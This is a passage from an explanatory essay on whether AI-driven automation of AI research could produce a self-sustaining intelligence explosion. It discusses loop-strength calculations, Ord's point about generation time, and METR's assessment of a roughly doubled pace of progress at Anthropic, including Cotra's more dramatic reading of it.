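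On the figures used so far, full automation would be close to the borderline. With a return to research of 1, the strength of the loop would be 1 if labour can fully replace computing, and 0.55 if labour's weight is 0.55. These calculations count only the number of AI researchers. Each one would also become more capable, which would make the loop stronger.

Dwarkesh Patel argues, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models suddenly became excellent, because researchers can check answers and let models practise thousands of times. He also expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much in a week as a human one, since it works about 10 times as fast and doesn't stop at night. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reply, in effect, that each step of AI progress has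 cost more than the one before. Patel's comparison probably holds for making code run faster, where a program can check the result in minutes, but it holds less well for ideas whose value becomes clear only in a large training run.

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that a self-sustaining loop can grow towards infinity at a fixed date only if its *generation time*, the time for one trip around the loop, falls rapidly towards zero. If the first generation of models takes 6 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. But if training and testing take at least a month per generation, only a limited number fit, however large the improvement each one brings. Ord shows that growth can still be faster than exponential in such cases.

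### A faster year at Anthropic

The newest evidence suggests that the loop has strengthened. After an 11-week investigation in which it examined internal data and interviewed staff, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main measurement, which is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, on the company's own version of the ECI (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

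METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but they do not explain why it has lasted. She gives METR's overall range for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. The measured change of pace is therefore better supported than the 80%.

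Anthropic was still adding people and chips, so its doubled pace does not show that the acceleration was self-sustaining. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a pace that settled at 1.9 times its old level would imply a loop strength of about 0.47, and the top of the interval, 2.8, would imply 0.64. Both are below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. This calculation assumes that AI caused the whole change and that the pace has settled. If the loop is still getting stronger, its present strength could be higher.

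Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, reads the result as far more dramatic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to the speedup in researchers' work:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving more than twice as fast, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
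2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of chips has not sped up, labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of the first range.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the speedup in labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She guesses that it is now about 10 times.

Her answer is close to what Anthropic's staff told METR. Those who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the answers were accurate and applied to research effort as a whole, that doubling would pass the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored less than 5 points higher. But the answers came from informal polls and interviews, and people in METR's first trial believed AI had sped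 them up when it had slowed them down.

Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks, which makes this extrapolation harder to dismiss. But people still directed the research, and much of the speedup came from using AI as an assistant. It is also hard to tell from one year of faster progress whether the pace is settling at twice its old level or has only begun to rise.
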